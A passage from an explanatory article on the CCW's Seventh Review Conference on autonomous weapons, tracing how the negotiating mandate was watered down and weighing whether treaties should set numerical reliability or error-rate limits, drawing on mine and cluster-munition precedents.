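The CCW's member states met from November 16 for its Seventh Review Conference, where they had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Most wanted a treaty. On October 29, a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW states to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published its count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

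The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that all the others support. The two main camps began with very different proposals. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol drafted within a year, with 25 days of talks in 2027.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the final night. The protocol was first replaced by an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then that presumption was removed. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".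 An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

Nihon Jiji Shimbun's description of the final document matches this account. The experts are to produce an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature. They will meet for ten days a year, starting on March 1, 2027. In 2028, they are to report and recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", according to Jurist, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

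A reliability figure in law has little effect unless the law also prohibits or restricts weapons that fall short of it, so the loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" matters to anyone who wants such a figure. The experts may still propose one, since their mandate includes examining whether existing law needs to be developed further. But the United States and Russia would both have to agree.

### Reliability figures in the law on mines

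The CCW already sets reliability requirements for mines, which also go off without a human decision. Its amended protocol on mines, agreed in 1996, requires at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. No more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If 10 percent fail to destroy themselves, the back-up mechanism that deactivates them can fail in only one in 100 of those, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

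States can therefore agree on a number by consensus, but this one was relatively easy to define because whether a mine destroys itself depends mostly on how its makers built it. The number of a drone's strikes that hit ambulances also depends on how many ambulances are on the road and what the enemy does to confuse the drone.

Cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, show that even a simple reliability standard can be hard to test and hard to meet. Israel's M85 bomblet had a self-destruct device and a reported failure rate of around 1 percent in tests, but researchers who surveyed strike sites in Lebanon after the 2006 war estimated that closer to 10 percent had failed to explode. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that from the end of 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped the deadline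 in 2017, after failing to obtain enough weapons that met the standard.

More than 100 states chose a different method in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. It sets no maximum failure rate and exempts only weapons with certain design features, including fewer than ten bomblets, each of which can detect and engage a single target. An inspector can check those features without test-firing the weapon. The ICRC's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature has the same advantage, because it is easier to check what a weapon is built to attack than how often it errs.

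### The case for and against a number

Two armies can both call their drones adequately reliable even if one army's drones fire on one harmless vehicle in 20 and the other's on one in 2,000. A legal maximum error rate would make such claims comparable. It would also give reviewers grounds to reject a weapon that a general wants, and give investigators a standard to check the weapon against after a disaster. It might reduce the pressure to rush, too, because a state that spent another year on testing would have less reason to fear that its rivals were fielding less reliable weapons in the meantime.

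A reliability standard would be difficult to write into law. A minimum precision would be almost meaningless by itself, because the same weapon's precision falls as targets become rarer. Lawmakers would have to limit the false-alarm rate instead and specify the test conditions. Manufacturers might then design for the test, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it.

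Secrecy would make the figure hard to enforce. Before the experts' report was adopted, Turkey stated that nothing in it should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Armies also have good reason to hide their test results, because an enemy could exploit any weakness they reveal. But a standard like "adequately reliable" would be just as hard to enforce, because outsiders couldn't check that either.

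Armies could also come to treat a permitted error rate as permission to make that many errors. If a treaty allowed one false alarm per 2,000 harmless vehicles, an army whose drones assessed a million such vehicles could strike 500 of them and remain within the limit. Its lawyers might cite the limit to defend strikes that a simple precaution would have prevented. Drafters could add that the figure is only a minimum standard and that every other duty still applies, but it is much less certain that commanders under pressure would treat it that way. If every military power had to accept the limit, it would probably be lenient.

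Supporters of a ban have their own reasons not to set a numerical standard. Stop Killer Robots argues for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, partly because people can reduce bias in these systems but can't eliminate it. Setting a maximum error rate for such weapons would mean accepting some rate of mistaken killing. For other autonomous weapons, the campaign wants control measures to be binding, and it told the experts that their draft could be read as a list of optional measures. Its allies would still need some kind of threshold, because nobody can predict a complex weapon perfectly and a ban on unpredictable weapons would have to define how much unpredictability is too much.

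States that prefer existing law object to any new limits. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States argued in a November working paper that a non-binding document would be easier to revise as technology changes, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. This is a fair objection to a fixed percentage, which might be out of date within a few years. But the United States also argued in the paper that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. That is a claim about error rates, so it is reasonable to ask a state that relies on it for its figures.

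A treaty could also require each state to set its own reliability figure before it fields a weapon, for a stated task and stated conditions, and to keep records that show whether the weapon meets it. Speakers in Geneva raised parts of this idea. The Utrecht speaker proposed that states keep operational logs detailed enough to review how a weapon had functioned, and Britain saw particular value in a voluntary exchange of practice on legal reviews. With such a requirement, lawmakers wouldn't need one number for both deserts and cities, and armies could keep most of their test data secret. But a state could set itself a very lenient figure, and other states might never find out unless the treaty gave someone outside that state's armed forces the right to see the records.
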